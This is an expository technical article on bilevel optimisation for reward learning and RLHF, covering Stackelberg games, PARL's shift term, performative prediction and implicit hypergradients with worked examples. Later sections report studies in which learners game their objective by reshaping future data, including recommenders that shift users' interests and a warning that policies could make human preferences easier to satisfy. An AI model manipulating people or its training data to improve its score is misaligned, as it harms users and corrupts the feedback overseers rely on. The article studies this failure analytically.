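# Bilevel optimisation for reward learning and preference alignment

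## Rewards, policies and two-level optimisation

Bilevel optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation that studies problems with another optimisation problem nested inside them. A decision-maker at the upper level fixes some quantity, the lower-level problem is solved given that quantity, and the upper-level decision is judged by the resulting solution. Pujara and Sinha (2025), in *A Review of Bilevel Optimization*, mention a government that pays farmers to keep their fertiliser use within a set range. The government chooses the payment, and each farmer chooses how much fertiliser to use with profit in mind. The pollution depends on the farmers' choices, so the government must predict their response before it can evaluate a payment.

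Reward learning is also a two-level problem. In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to behave from a numerical reward that a designer has to supply. The designer cares about the trained behaviour but can control it only through the reward. To improve the reward, the designer needs to know how the trained behaviour would change if the reward changed slightly. Most of the mathematics of bilevel reward learning is about computing or approximating that change.

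### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a language model, the state is the prompt together with the text so far, an action is the next word or word fragment, and the reward often comes only once, for the finished answer.

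A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, determine the policy. Running the policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

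The standard tool for training large policies is the policy gradient, the derivative of the expected return with respect to θ. The policy gradient theorem expresses this derivative as an average over trajectories that the policy generates. Each trajectory contributes the direction in θ that would make its chosen actions more probable, weighted by the return that followed. Actions that preceded high returns therefore become more likely, and the trainer can use samples from the environment without a formula for its transition probabilities.

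Expected return alone has an awkward property. When two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is optimal, so there is no such thing as *the* optimal policy. Entropy regularisation removes the tie by paying the policy for randomness. It adds to each step's reward a bonus τH, where H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of the action probabilities in that state. The entropy is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely, and the temperature τ sets the price of randomness in units of reward. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, work with finitely many states and actions and build on a known result for this setting: with the bonus in place there is exactly one optimal policy, and it is a softmax of the action values,

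π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s, a)/τ) / Σₐ′ exp(Q*(s, a′)/τ).

The action value Q*(s, a) is the reward for taking a in s plus the discounted value of behaving optimally from then on, including later entropy bonuses. If one action's value is τ higher than another's, it is e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen, and no action has probability zero. Q* depends on what the optimal policy does in every later state, so the formula alone doesn't solve the problem. But it makes the optimal policy a smooth function of the action values, which matters a great deal when the reward changes.

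### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. For example, people can usually tell which of two summaries is better without being able to state a formula for the quality of a summary. A reward model is a function r_φ, typically a neural network with parameters φ, that assigns a number to an action or a complete answer and is used in place of such a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to obtain and use a reward model. Yang and colleagues trace the framework to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

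The pipeline begins with comparisons. People look at two trajectories, or two answers to the same prompt, and mark the one they prefer. The next step fits the reward model to these labels, and for this it needs an assumption about how preferences arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one item to another is a logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

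P(d₁ preferred to d₂) = σ(R_φ(d₁) − R_φ(d₂)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where R_φ(d) is the total reward that the model gives to d. Equal rewards mean a coin toss. A lead of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, and a lead of 2 about 0.88. Fitting consists in choosing φ to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability that the model gave to the label people actually chose. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to the rewards of both items changes nothing, and comparisons cannot settle the absolute level of the reward.

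Finally, the trainer freezes φ and improves the policy on r_φ, usually with a policy gradient method. For language models, training starts from a model that already writes competently, and the objective normally subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from that model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It discourages the policy from drifting into kinds of text that the reward model has learned little about. A team may repeat the cycle with new comparisons, but within each round the team fits the reward model before training the policy, and the fitting step uses no information about how the trained policy would respond to a change in φ.

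### Leaders and followers

A bilevel formulation puts that response into the problem. In the notation of reward learning it reads

minimise f(φ, θ*(φ)) over φ, where θ*(φ) maximises J(φ, θ) over θ.

Training the policy maximises the lower objective J, which is the expected return under the reward with parameters φ, plus any entropy bonus. The policy that maximises J, written θ*(φ), is the best response to φ. The upper objective f measures how far the result is from what the designer wanted, and may depend on φ directly, on the policy, or on both. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, describe the same structure as a leader who sets the parameters of a Markov decision process and a follower who solves it and returns the optimal policy. Their version is slightly more general because the leader may change the transition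 probabilities as well as the reward.

The words "leader" and "follower" come from economics. In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed two firms that sell the same good and choose their outputs at the same time. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg changed one assumption, so that one firm (the leader) moves first and knows how the other (the follower) will react. *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2010) is the English translation of his book. In the publisher's blurb, the economist Eric Maskin remarks that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, a later concept in game theory that requires every player's plan to stay optimal at each stage of the game.

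Salas (2025) solves both the Cournot and Stackelberg versions in general form in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*. To illustrate the difference, suppose each firm earns a margin of 12 − q₁ − q₂ per unit, where q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs. In Cournot's version, each firm produces 4 units and earns 16. In Stackelberg's, the leader knows that the follower will respond to any q₁ by producing (12 − q₁)/2. The leader therefore produces 6 units and earns 18, while the follower produces 3 and earns 9.

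The leader's advantage comes from the follower's response. At the Cournot outputs, a small increase in q₁ would not raise the leader's profit if the follower's output stayed fixed, which is why the point is an equilibrium. But the follower cuts its output by half a unit for every unit the leader adds, so the margin falls by less than it otherwise would and the leader's profit rises. A calculation that held the follower's output fixed would miss this gain.

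Sinha, Malo and Deb (2017), in *A Review on Bilevel Optimization*, trace the field to two roots, game theory and mathematical programming, which is the general theory of optimising under constraints. The mathematical programming work starts with Bracken and McGill (1973), in *Mathematical Programs with Optimization Problems in the Constraints*. An ordinary constraint requires a formula to stay below some number. Bracken and McGill allowed a constraint to contain its own optimisation problem, which could be a linear program, a nonlinear program or certain kinds of game, and looked for conditions under which the whole problem remained convex and therefore tractable. According to Wang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathematical Programming with Equilibrium Constraints (MPECs) and Bilevel Optimization*, the early models of this type came from defence, production and marketing, and the lower level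 represented the best reply of an opponent or competitor.

### When the best response is not unique

Writing θ*(φ) as a function assumes that the follower has a single best response. Salas gives a small example where this fails. The leader chooses a number x to minimise |x| + y, and the follower chooses y between 0 and 1 to minimise −xy. The follower picks 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, but at x = 0 every y is optimal, so the leader's objective has no definite value.

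There are two common ways to complete the definition. The optimistic version assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, which makes x = 0 the solution. The pessimistic version assumes that the follower breaks ties against the leader, and the example then has no solution, because the leader's result keeps improving as x approaches zero from below but is suddenly worse at zero. Pujara and Sinha note that the optimistic version is more tractable, because under suitable convexity and regularity assumptions it reduces to a single-level problem, whereas the pessimistic version in effect adds a third level.

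Salas's follower can also be read as a reinforcement learner. If y is the probability of taking an action that earns x, and the alternative earns nothing, then minimising −xy is the same as maximising expected reward. Without an entropy bonus, even this simple learner's best response jumps from never taking the action to always taking it as x rises through zero. Entropy regularisation replaces the jump with a smooth curve and makes the best response unique. As Wang points out for bilevel problems generally, a unique response reduces the problem to optimisation over the upper-level variable alone.

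Sinha and colleagues report that bilevel programming is strongly NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. They also report that a polynomial-time method is unlikely even for linear problems whose lower level always has a unique solution. Algorithms for reward learning mostly seek only local improvement, starting from some reward and repeatedly adjusting it in a direction that lowers f.

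Finding such a direction requires derivatives. The gradient of a function is the vector of its first partial derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. The Hessian is the matrix of second partial derivatives and describes how the gradient changes. For n parameters it has n² entries, which is too many to write out for a large network. The hypergradient is the total derivative of f(φ, θ*(φ)) with respect to φ. It includes the direct effect of φ on f, with the policy held fixed, and the indirect effect through the change in the best response θ*(φ). In Stackelberg's market the leader's gain came entirely from the indirect effect, and in reward learning the hypergradient can come entirely from it too. Implicit differentiation uses the condition that defines the best response to derive a formula for the hypergradient.

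That formula requires the best response to be unique and to vary smoothly. Strong convexity is the textbook guarantee of this. A function is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount in every direction and at every point, so it has no flat stretches and only one minimiser. Since the lower level maximises J, the condition applies to −J. Shen and colleagues observe that implicit-gradient methods typically assume strong convexity, but that the discounted return in reinforcement learning is known to violate it. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions, the best known being the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, and for arguments that use the structure of the softmax policy.

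### A two-action example

Take a single state and two actions, A and B, with one choice to make before the episode ends. Action A earns φ and action B earns 0. Let p be the probability of A and let θ be its logit, θ = log(p/(1 − p)), so that p = σ(θ). The lower level maximises

J(φ, θ) = pφ + τH(p), with H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

With respect to p, H has derivative −θ and J therefore has derivative φ − τθ, which vanishes at θ*(φ) = φ/τ. The softmax formula gives the same result, since the action values are φ and 0 and so p = exp(φ/τ)/(exp(φ/τ) + 1) = σ(φ/τ). With φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the best response is θ* = 2, and the trained policy takes A with probability about 0.881.

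Now suppose the designer wants A half the time. The upper objective is f = ½(p − 0.5)², which is about 0.0725 at φ = 1. Other rewards, each with the policy trained to its optimum at τ = 0.5, give the following.

| Reward φ for A | Best response θ* | Probability p of A | Upper objective f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.0725 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.858 | 0.0641 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.0267 |
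| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.0267 |

The answer is φ = 0, which gives both actions the same reward and leaves the entropy bonus to make the policy mix them. φ does not appear in the formula for f, so it affects f only through the best response. Someone who held the policy at θ = 2 and differentiated f with respect to φ would get zero, and might wrongly conclude that the reward needed no adjustment.

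With no entropy bonus (τ = 0), every p would be optimal at φ = 0. On the pessimistic reading, every reward would then score f = 0.125, because the policy could always end up at p = 0 or p = 1. A small positive temperature τ removes the ambiguity, but nearly all of the change in p still happens in a narrow band around φ = 0. At τ = 0.1, the policy takes A with probability above 0.999 at both φ = 1 and φ = 0.9, so a designer who started in that range would see almost no effect from a modest change in the reward.

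The designer can read the answer off the table when there is only one reward parameter and an exact formula for θ*. In a realistic problem, each row would require a full training run, and φ might have millions of components, too many to vary one at a time. The hypergradient gives the effects of all these components at once, if the designer can compute it.

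## How reward learning becomes a two-level problem

In the two-action example, the designer wanted action A half the time, and f measured the distance from that target. In practice, the designer has to choose a measurable f, and that choice determines what the hypergradient pushes the reward towards. In reward shaping, the designer has a true reward and uses it to judge policies trained on a different one. In preference learning, there is no true reward, so the designer judges the reward model by how well it predicts people's comparisons.

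### Shaping a reward

A robot that earns 1 for opening a door and 0 for everything else learns nothing until it opens the door by accident. A shaped reward might also pay it for moving its hand towards the handle. Yang and colleagues present shaping as a remedy for sparse rewards of this kind, and for rewards that are partly wrong. The inputs are the true task, with its own reward, and a family of candidate rewards r_φ. The outputs are a choice of φ and the policy that results from training on it. Formally,

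minimise −V̄(θ*(φ)) over φ, where θ*(φ) maximises J(φ, θ) over θ.

Here V̄(θ) is the expected true return of the policy θ. As in the two-action example, φ affects the upper objective only through the best response.

Reward shaping helps in practice because real training is slow and often gets stuck. The formula does not quite capture this motivation, because it evaluates the policy only after training has reached its optimum. If the two levels differ only in their rewards and the family r_φ contains the true reward, the true reward is already an optimal choice, since no policy can beat the one that maximises the true objective.

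The upper level plays a larger role when the levels differ in other ways, and Yang and colleagues allow each its own transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature. Suppose the true return counts only reward, with 1 for action A and 0 for B, while training adds an entropy bonus with τ = 0.5. A policy trained on the true reward takes A with probability 0.881. Training with a shaped reward of 3 for A raises this probability to 0.998, which also raises the true return. A still larger reward would raise the return further, so the problem has a solution only if φ is bounded. Shen and colleagues assume that φ lies in a closed and bounded set.

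### Comparisons drawn from the learner's own policy

Alternating RLHF repeats the cycle of reward fitting and policy training, and the latest policy supplies the trajectories for each new batch of comparisons. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, object to the refitting step. It treats the comparisons as given, although they came from a policy that depends on φ. Their alternative puts the dependence into the upper objective:

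minimise f(φ, θ*(φ)) = E[ℓ_φ(d₁, d₂, y)] over φ, with d₁ and d₂ sampled from the policy θ*(φ),

ℓ_φ(d₁, d₂, y) = −y log P_φ(d₁ preferred to d₂) − (1 − y) log P_φ(d₂ preferred to d₁).

The label y is 1 if a person prefers d₁ and 0 otherwise, P_φ is the Bradley–Terry probability, and θ*(φ) again maximises the return under r_φ. The inputs are an environment without a reward, a family of reward models, and people to label the pairs the policy produces. The outputs are a reward model and its optimal policy.

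Whether the two levels can be solved separately depends on where d₁ and d₂ come from. If they come from a fixed dataset of N comparisons, the upper objective is the average of ℓ_φ over those comparisons and does not depend on θ. The hypergradient is then the ordinary derivative with respect to φ, and fitting φ once, freezing it and then optimising the policy gives the same answer as solving the nested problem. If d₁ and d₂ come from the policy θ*(φ), each candidate φ has its own dataset, and evaluating f at a new φ requires knowing what the retrained policy would do. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that this falls outside standard stochastic bilevel optimisation, where the distribution of the upper-level data does not depend on the lower-level solution.

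They also treat incentive design as the same kind of two-level problem, in which a government sets tax rates and households respond by choosing how much to work and buy. Shen and colleagues add Stackelberg Markov games, in which the leader's policy alters the follower's rewards and transitions.

### Splitting the gradient

Let ρ(d; θ) be the probability that the policy θ produces the trajectory d, and let h(y | d₁, d₂) be the probability that a person gives the label y. The expected loss is a sum over all pairs and labels:

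f = Σ ℓ_φ(d₁, d₂, y) · h(y | d₁, d₂) · ρ(d₁; θ*(φ)) · ρ(d₂; θ*(φ)).

φ appears in the loss and again in the two trajectory probabilities. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

∇f = E[∇_φ ℓ_φ] + E[ℓ_φ · (∇_φ log ρ(d₁; θ*(φ)) + ∇_φ log ρ(d₂; θ*(φ)))].

The logarithms come from the identity ∇ρ = ρ ∇log ρ, which turns the derivative of a probability into an average over samples. The policy gradient theorem uses the same identity.

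We call E[∇_φ ℓ_φ] the fit term. For a single pair, it equals (P_φ − y) times the difference between the gradients of the two total rewards, where P_φ is the predicted probability that d₁ wins. A descent step raises the reward of the chosen item relative to the other, and raises it more when the model gave that choice a lower probability. A trainer can compute the fit term for any differentiable reward model without knowing how the policy responds to changes in the reward.

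The rest is the shift term, which measures how the mix of comparisons changes when the reward changes. The loss ℓ_φ takes the place of the negated return in an ordinary policy gradient, so descent makes trajectories rarer if they tend to appear in high-loss pairs. The human label probabilities h drop out of the derivative because they depend only on the two trajectories, and the environment's transition probabilities drop out too. This leaves ∇_φ log ρ as the sum of ∇_φ log π(a|s) over the steps of the trajectory, where π is the best-response policy. Computing this sum requires the derivative of θ*(φ).

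Alternating RLHF drops the shift term. Each refit follows only the fit term on the current batch of comparisons, so its gradient does not include how retraining will change the policy and, through it, the next batch. In reward shaping, by contrast, the true return does not contain φ, so the fit term is zero and the shift term is the whole gradient.

### The price of an even split

Whether alternating RLHF loses anything by dropping the shift term depends on whether a lower f means a better reward. Cross-entropy is the sum of the reward model's error and the entropy of the labels. The error is the KL divergence from people's actual label probabilities to the predicted ones, and the entropy is the part that no prediction can reduce. If people split 50:50 on a pair and the model predicts exactly that, the expected loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If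 they split 90:10 and the model predicts that exactly, the loss is 0.325 nats. Replacing a 50:50 comparison with a 90:10 one therefore lowers the loss by 0.368 nats without making the reward model more accurate, and the shift term includes the gradient for such replacements.

The two-action setting shows the effect. People prefer A to B 90% of the time, and choose either sample with equal probability when both are the same action. The reward is φ for A and 0 for B, so the correct value under the Bradley–Terry model is φ = log 9, about 2.2. With τ = 1, the best-response policy takes A with probability p = σ(φ), and a pair contains one A and one B with probability 2p(1 − p). Identical pairs have a loss of 0.693 for any φ.

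| Reward φ for A | Probability p of A | Share of mixed pairs | Loss on a mixed pair | Overall loss f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.470 | 0.524 | 0.614 |
| 1.1 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 0.397 | 0.582 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | 0.180 | 0.325 | 0.627 |
| 3.0 | 0.953 | 0.090 | 0.349 | 0.662 |

The loss on a mixed pair is lowest at φ = 2.2, the correct value. A trainer with a fixed dataset would find this value with any nonzero share of mixed pairs, and so would a trainer who alternated. But the overall loss is lowest at about 1.1. At φ = 2.2 the fit term is zero and the shift term is about 0.053, so a designer who follows the full gradient lowers φ. Even with unlimited data and a reward family that contains the true reward, the resulting reward model predicts a 75:25 split where people split 90:10, and the policy takes the better action less often.

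Discarding identical pairs removes the problem in this example, but it returns when there are three answers, two of them good and evenly matched and the third poor enough to lose 90:10 to either. A comparison between the good answers has a loss of 0.693 and a comparison with the poor one has a loss of 0.325, so a policy that writes the poor answer more often can lower f. The designer can get such a policy only by distorting the reward. The fit term is zero at a perfect fit, so a small distortion there does not worsen the fit to first order, while the change in the mix of comparisons does lower f to first order. The true reward therefore minimises f only if the shift term is also zero.

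### The authors' case for the term

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that an evaluation should cover the trajectories a policy later generates, because its reward model can fit the comparisons collected so far and still fail on those trajectories. Policies also drift as data and environments change, so a check on the initial trajectories gives no assurance about later ones. Since the designer influences the policy through φ, they argue, an objective that omits this influence is wrong. Shen and colleagues likewise describe the PARL objective as "corrected".

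Alternating RLHF already addresses the part of this complaint about stale data, because it collects fresh comparisons in every round. The shift term adds a way to anticipate the next round. If f is the objective, the shift term is needed, because the fit term alone is not the derivative of f, but the table casts doubt on whether f is the right objective.

In *SAIL*, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) apply the formulation to language models, where the lower level includes a KL penalty, and find the same two terms. They also argue that the shift term is most favourable when the policy generates pairs of responses that are as diverse as possible, which makes exploration efficient. The table partly supports this argument, since the policy produces A and B together about twice as often at φ = 1.1 as at φ = 2.2, and only such pairs carry information.

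But the objective favours diversity in the form of a wide gap in predicted reward that people then confirm. Suppose the reward model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer an answer, but they reject it 90% of the time. The expected loss on that pair is 2.08 nats, and the shift term pushes the policy strongly away from producing the pair. Someone looking for mistakes in the reward model would want many more such pairs.

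The experimental evidence is inconclusive. Chakraborty and colleagues used simulated teachers in place of people, scored policies by their true return, and reported faster learning than two alternating baselines. Easier comparisons alone would not produce that result, so the method helped on those tasks. Ding and colleagues found that one of their variants became unstable and performed worse when the added gradient's coefficient was above 0.4. In that variant the language model also labelled its own responses, which adds another gradient term, so the shift term may not be the cause.

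One possible repair is to subtract the label entropy from the loss, leaving only the reward model's error. This error is never negative and is zero at the true reward whatever the policy, so the true reward would again minimise f. But estimating the entropy means asking several people about the same pair, which makes labelling more expensive. The other incentive would also remain, because an imperfect reward model could still reduce its measured error by steering the policy away from pairs it gets wrong.

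### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction in statistics, for predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that judges an applicant risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(φ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters φ. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on its own D(φ). A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data from its own deployment, with those data held fixed. Retraining a stable model on those data therefore leaves it unchanged.

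In reward learning, D(φ) is the distribution of comparisons that the best-response policy generates. The performative optimum is the solution to the PARL objective. Alternating RLHF is what Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation, and when it converges, it reaches a stable point. In the table, the stable point is 2.2 and the optimum is 1.1.

"Performative Prediction" gives the example of a biased coin. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εφX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. The forecast is ½ + φX and the loss is the squared error. The stable point is φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = ε = 0.2 and X = 1. The stable forecast is 0.75, and the outcome then occurs 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 0.833, and the outcome then occurs 76.7% of the time. The optimal forecast is less accurate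 but has a lower loss (0.1833 against 0.1875), because it pushes the coin further from an even split and so makes the outcome easier to predict. The distortion exaggerates the effect of X here, whereas it shrank the reward in the comparison example.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two goals nearly coincide when the loss is strongly convex and D(φ) changes slowly with φ. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) states that, as a consequence, a small enough shift does not need to be modelled explicitly. Reward learning can fail to meet both conditions. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so it is not strongly convex without an extra penalty on φ. A low temperature also makes the policy very sensitive to the reward. At τ = 0.5 in the comparison example, the stable point stays at 2.2 while the optimum falls to about 0.7.

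Stability is also the easier goal to reach. Perdomo and colleagues needed smoothness, strong convexity and a sufficiently insensitive D(φ) to show that retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition on D(φ). It shows that any online algorithm converges to stability if its regret, meaning its excess loss over the best fixed model in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce the number of rounds, on the grounds that deploying a model often takes far more resources than collecting data. The same concern applies to reward learning, where each deployment is a policy training run.

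*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, examines whether anyone should want the optimum. A recommender system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike call the second route a form of cheating in many cases, including news recommendation. Such an incentive exists whenever the behaviour would improve the score, but it stays hidden if the learning algorithm does not respond to it.

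They built a small test of the difference. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its variance at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test by not exploiting this effect. Population-based training adds an outer loop, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With this loop, many learners did exploit the effect, although the loss function had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

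Like the plain learner, alternating RLHF gives the policy no credit in its updates for changing future data. The shift term adds that credit directly, whereas population-based training added it through selection. PARL assumes that h, the way people label a given pair, is fixed, so the policy gets credit only for changing which pairs are compared. Krueger and colleagues warn that this assumption may not hold when training on human feedback, since a system can improve its performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If a policy's outputs did change how people label, h would also depend on φ, and the gradient would gain a third term that rewards making people more predictable.

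## Implicit differentiation of the learned policy

The shift term contains the derivative of the best response θ*(φ). Outside toy problems, nobody has a formula for θ*(φ) to differentiate, only a training procedure that takes a reward and returns a policy. Implicit differentiation instead gets the derivative from the fact that the gradient of J with respect to θ is zero at a maximum. The gradient must be zero again after the reward changes and the policy retrains, which determines how θ* changes with φ.

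### Differentiating the optimality condition

The condition is

∇_θ J(φ, θ*(φ)) = 0 for every φ.

The left-hand side stays at zero as φ varies, so its total derivative with respect to φ is zero too. φ appears in it twice, directly through the reward and indirectly through θ*, and the chain rule gives a term for each:

∇²_θφ J + ∇²_θθ J · (dθ*/dφ) = 0.

With m policy parameters and n reward parameters, ∇²_θφ J is an m × n matrix, the mixed derivative. It measures how the policy gradient changes when the reward changes and the policy does not. ∇²_θθ J is the m × m Hessian of the lower objective, which measures how the policy gradient changes when the policy moves. A change in the reward makes the policy gradient nonzero at the old optimum, and θ* has to move far enough for the Hessian term to cancel it. Solving for the movement gives

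dθ*/dφ = −[∇²_θθ J]⁻¹ ∇²_θφ J.

A given change in the reward moves the optimum of J only slightly if the peak is sharp, because the Hessian is large there, but moves it a long way if the peak is nearly flat.

Inserting this derivative into the chain rule for f(φ, θ*(φ)) gives the hypergradient:

∇f = ∇_φ f − (∇²_θφ J)ᵀ [∇²_θθ J]⁻¹ ∇_θ f.

In preference learning, ∇_φ f is the fit term and everything after it is the shift term. A trainer can estimate the factor ∇_θ f as an ordinary policy gradient.

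The order of the multiplications determines how many linear systems must be solved. Multiplying from the left requires computing all m × n entries of dθ*/dφ, with a separate linear system for each reward parameter. Multiplying from the right requires solving only one system, ∇²_θθ J · v = ∇_θ f, however many parameters the reward has. The solution v is then multiplied by the transposed mixed derivative.

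The formula also does not depend on how the policy reached its optimum. *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) uses this property in meta-learning, where the upper level chooses starting parameters from which a model can adapt quickly to new tasks. The method needs only the end point of the inner training, so it can use any inner optimiser, even a non-differentiable one, and its memory use does not grow with the number of training steps.

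### The two-action example again

In the two-action example, the policy gradient is

∂J/∂θ = p(1 − p)(φ − τθ).

Its derivative with respect to φ is p(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to θ has two terms, but one contains the factor φ − τθ, which is zero at the optimum, leaving only −τp(1 − p). At φ = 1 and τ = 0.5, where p = 0.881, the factors are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula at the optimum | Value |
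|---|---|---|
| Hessian of J | −τp(1 − p) | −0.0525 |
| Mixed derivative | p(1 − p) | 0.105 |
| Response dθ*/dφ | 0.105 / 0.0525 = 1/τ | 2 |
| Policy gradient of f | (p − 0.5)p(1 − p) | 0.040 |
| Hypergradient | 2 × 0.040 | 0.080 |

The response of 2 agrees with the exact solution θ* = φ/τ. The hypergradient is positive, so the designer should lower φ. Retraining at φ = 0.9 reduces f from 0.0725 to 0.0641, an average slope of about 0.084. This differs slightly from the hypergradient because the slope of f increases from 0.080 to 0.087 over that interval.

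### When the Hessian has no inverse

The implicit function theorem justifies these steps if ∇_θ J is continuously differentiable near (φ, θ*) and the Hessian at that point is invertible. Then every slightly different reward has exactly one stationary point close to θ*, which varies smoothly with φ at the rate the formula gives. This guarantee is only local. If J has two peaks and a change in the reward makes the lower one higher than the other, the true best response jumps to the new highest peak, but the formula still describes how the old peak moves.

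If the Hessian is singular (has no inverse), θ can move in at least one direction without changing the policy gradient to first order. This is sometimes harmless. Suppose the two actions in the example had separate logits, θ_A and θ_B. Adding the same number to both would leave the policy unchanged, so the 2 × 2 Hessian would be singular even though the optimal policy is unique. The equation for dθ*/dφ would then have many solutions, but a solver could return any of them because they would all imply the same change in the action probabilities.

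The failure is serious when the optimum diverges or does not exist. As τ falls towards zero in the example, the Hessian −τp(1 − p) vanishes and θ* = φ/τ diverges. At τ = 0 with a positive φ, increasing θ always increases the expected return, so no finite θ satisfies the optimality condition. The lower level of PARL, as Chakraborty and colleagues write it, maximises expected return without an entropy bonus, so it has this defect in the two-action problem. They exclude such cases by assuming a unique optimum and a Hessian whose eigenvalues are bounded away from zero.

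Rajeswaran and colleagues addressed the same difficulty by adding a quadratic penalty to the lower-level problem for moving away from the starting parameters. A strong enough penalty makes that problem strongly convex. Entropy regularisation has a similar effect for policies, although it does not make J concave everywhere. Constraints on the policy create a further obstacle. According to *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026), non-unique solutions and changes in which constraints bind both hinder the use of implicit hypergradients. Its method instead differentiates the distribution of policies that a training algorithm produces.

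### The A-PARL algorithm

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the A-PARL algorithm in August 2023 to solve the PARL problem. Each round runs K policy-gradient steps under the current reward, sampling N new trajectories at each step, and uses the resulting parameters θᴷ in place of θ*. The algorithm then evaluates the Hessian and the mixed derivative at θᴷ and combines them into an approximate dθ*/dφ. It inserts this into the shift term, adds the fit term and updates the reward once. After T rounds, it returns the last reward and the last policy.

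Replacing θ* with θᴷ introduces an error, because the derivation requires the policy gradient to be zero. Away from the optimum, the Hessian in the two-action example is p(1 − p)[(1 − 2p)(φ − τθ) − τ]. The true optimum is θ* = 2 and the true response is 2. If training stops at θ = 1, the formula gives a response of 1.37. If it stops at θ = −1, the formula gives −5.2, because the Hessian is positive there instead of negative. More policy steps per round fix this problem but require more samples.

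The derivatives themselves come from averages over trajectories. Let X_t be the sum of log π(a_j|s_j) over the steps j = 0 to t, which is the log-probability of the actions taken so far. Its gradient ∇X_t with respect to θ is a sum of score functions, where a score function is the gradient of the log-probability of one action. The policy gradient is then

∇_θ J = E[Σ_t γᵗ r_φ(s_t, a_t) ∇X_t].

For a fixed policy, φ enters this expression only through the reward. The mixed derivative therefore needs only ∇_φ r_φ in place of r_φ:

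∇²_θφ J = E[Σ_t γᵗ ∇X_t (∇_φ r_φ(s_t, a_t))ᵀ].

Both averages can use the same trajectories. The Hessian takes more care.

### What A-PARL's Hessian leaves out

Chakraborty and colleagues give the Hessian of the lower objective as

E[Σ_t γᵗ r_φ(s_t, a_t) ∇²X_t],

where ∇²X_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-probability. This "short Hessian" is what results from differentiating the policy gradient inside the expectation while holding the distribution of trajectories fixed. But the policy generates the trajectories, so their distribution depends on θ as well.

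*A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the policy gradient from a rule that covers both kinds of dependence. For a quantity Y that depends on θ and on a trajectory with action log-probability X, the rule is ∇E[Y] = E[∇Y + Y∇X]. Applying it a second time, to the policy gradient, gives the full Hessian of an expected return:

∇²_θθ J = E[Σ_t γᵗ r_φ(s_t, a_t) (∇²X_t + ∇X_t ∇X_tᵀ)].

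The short Hessian lacks the products of score functions, ∇X_t ∇X_tᵀ. This resembles the omission of the shift term in alternating RLHF, but it occurs in a derivative one order higher.

The two-action example shows how large the omission can be. If we count the entropy bonus −τ log π(a|s) as part of the reward, then at φ = 1 and τ = 0.5 the total is 1 + 0.063 for A and 0 + 1.063 for B. These totals must be equal at the optimum, since otherwise shifting probability to the better action would improve the policy. With the bonus counted this way, the Hessian has three parts. The third exists because the bonus, unlike an ordinary reward, changes with θ.

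| Part of the Hessian | Value |
|---|---|
| Total reward × second derivative of the log-probability (the short Hessian) | −0.112 |
| Total reward × squared score function | +0.112 |
| Effect of θ on the entropy bonus | −0.0525 |
| Full Hessian | −0.0525 |

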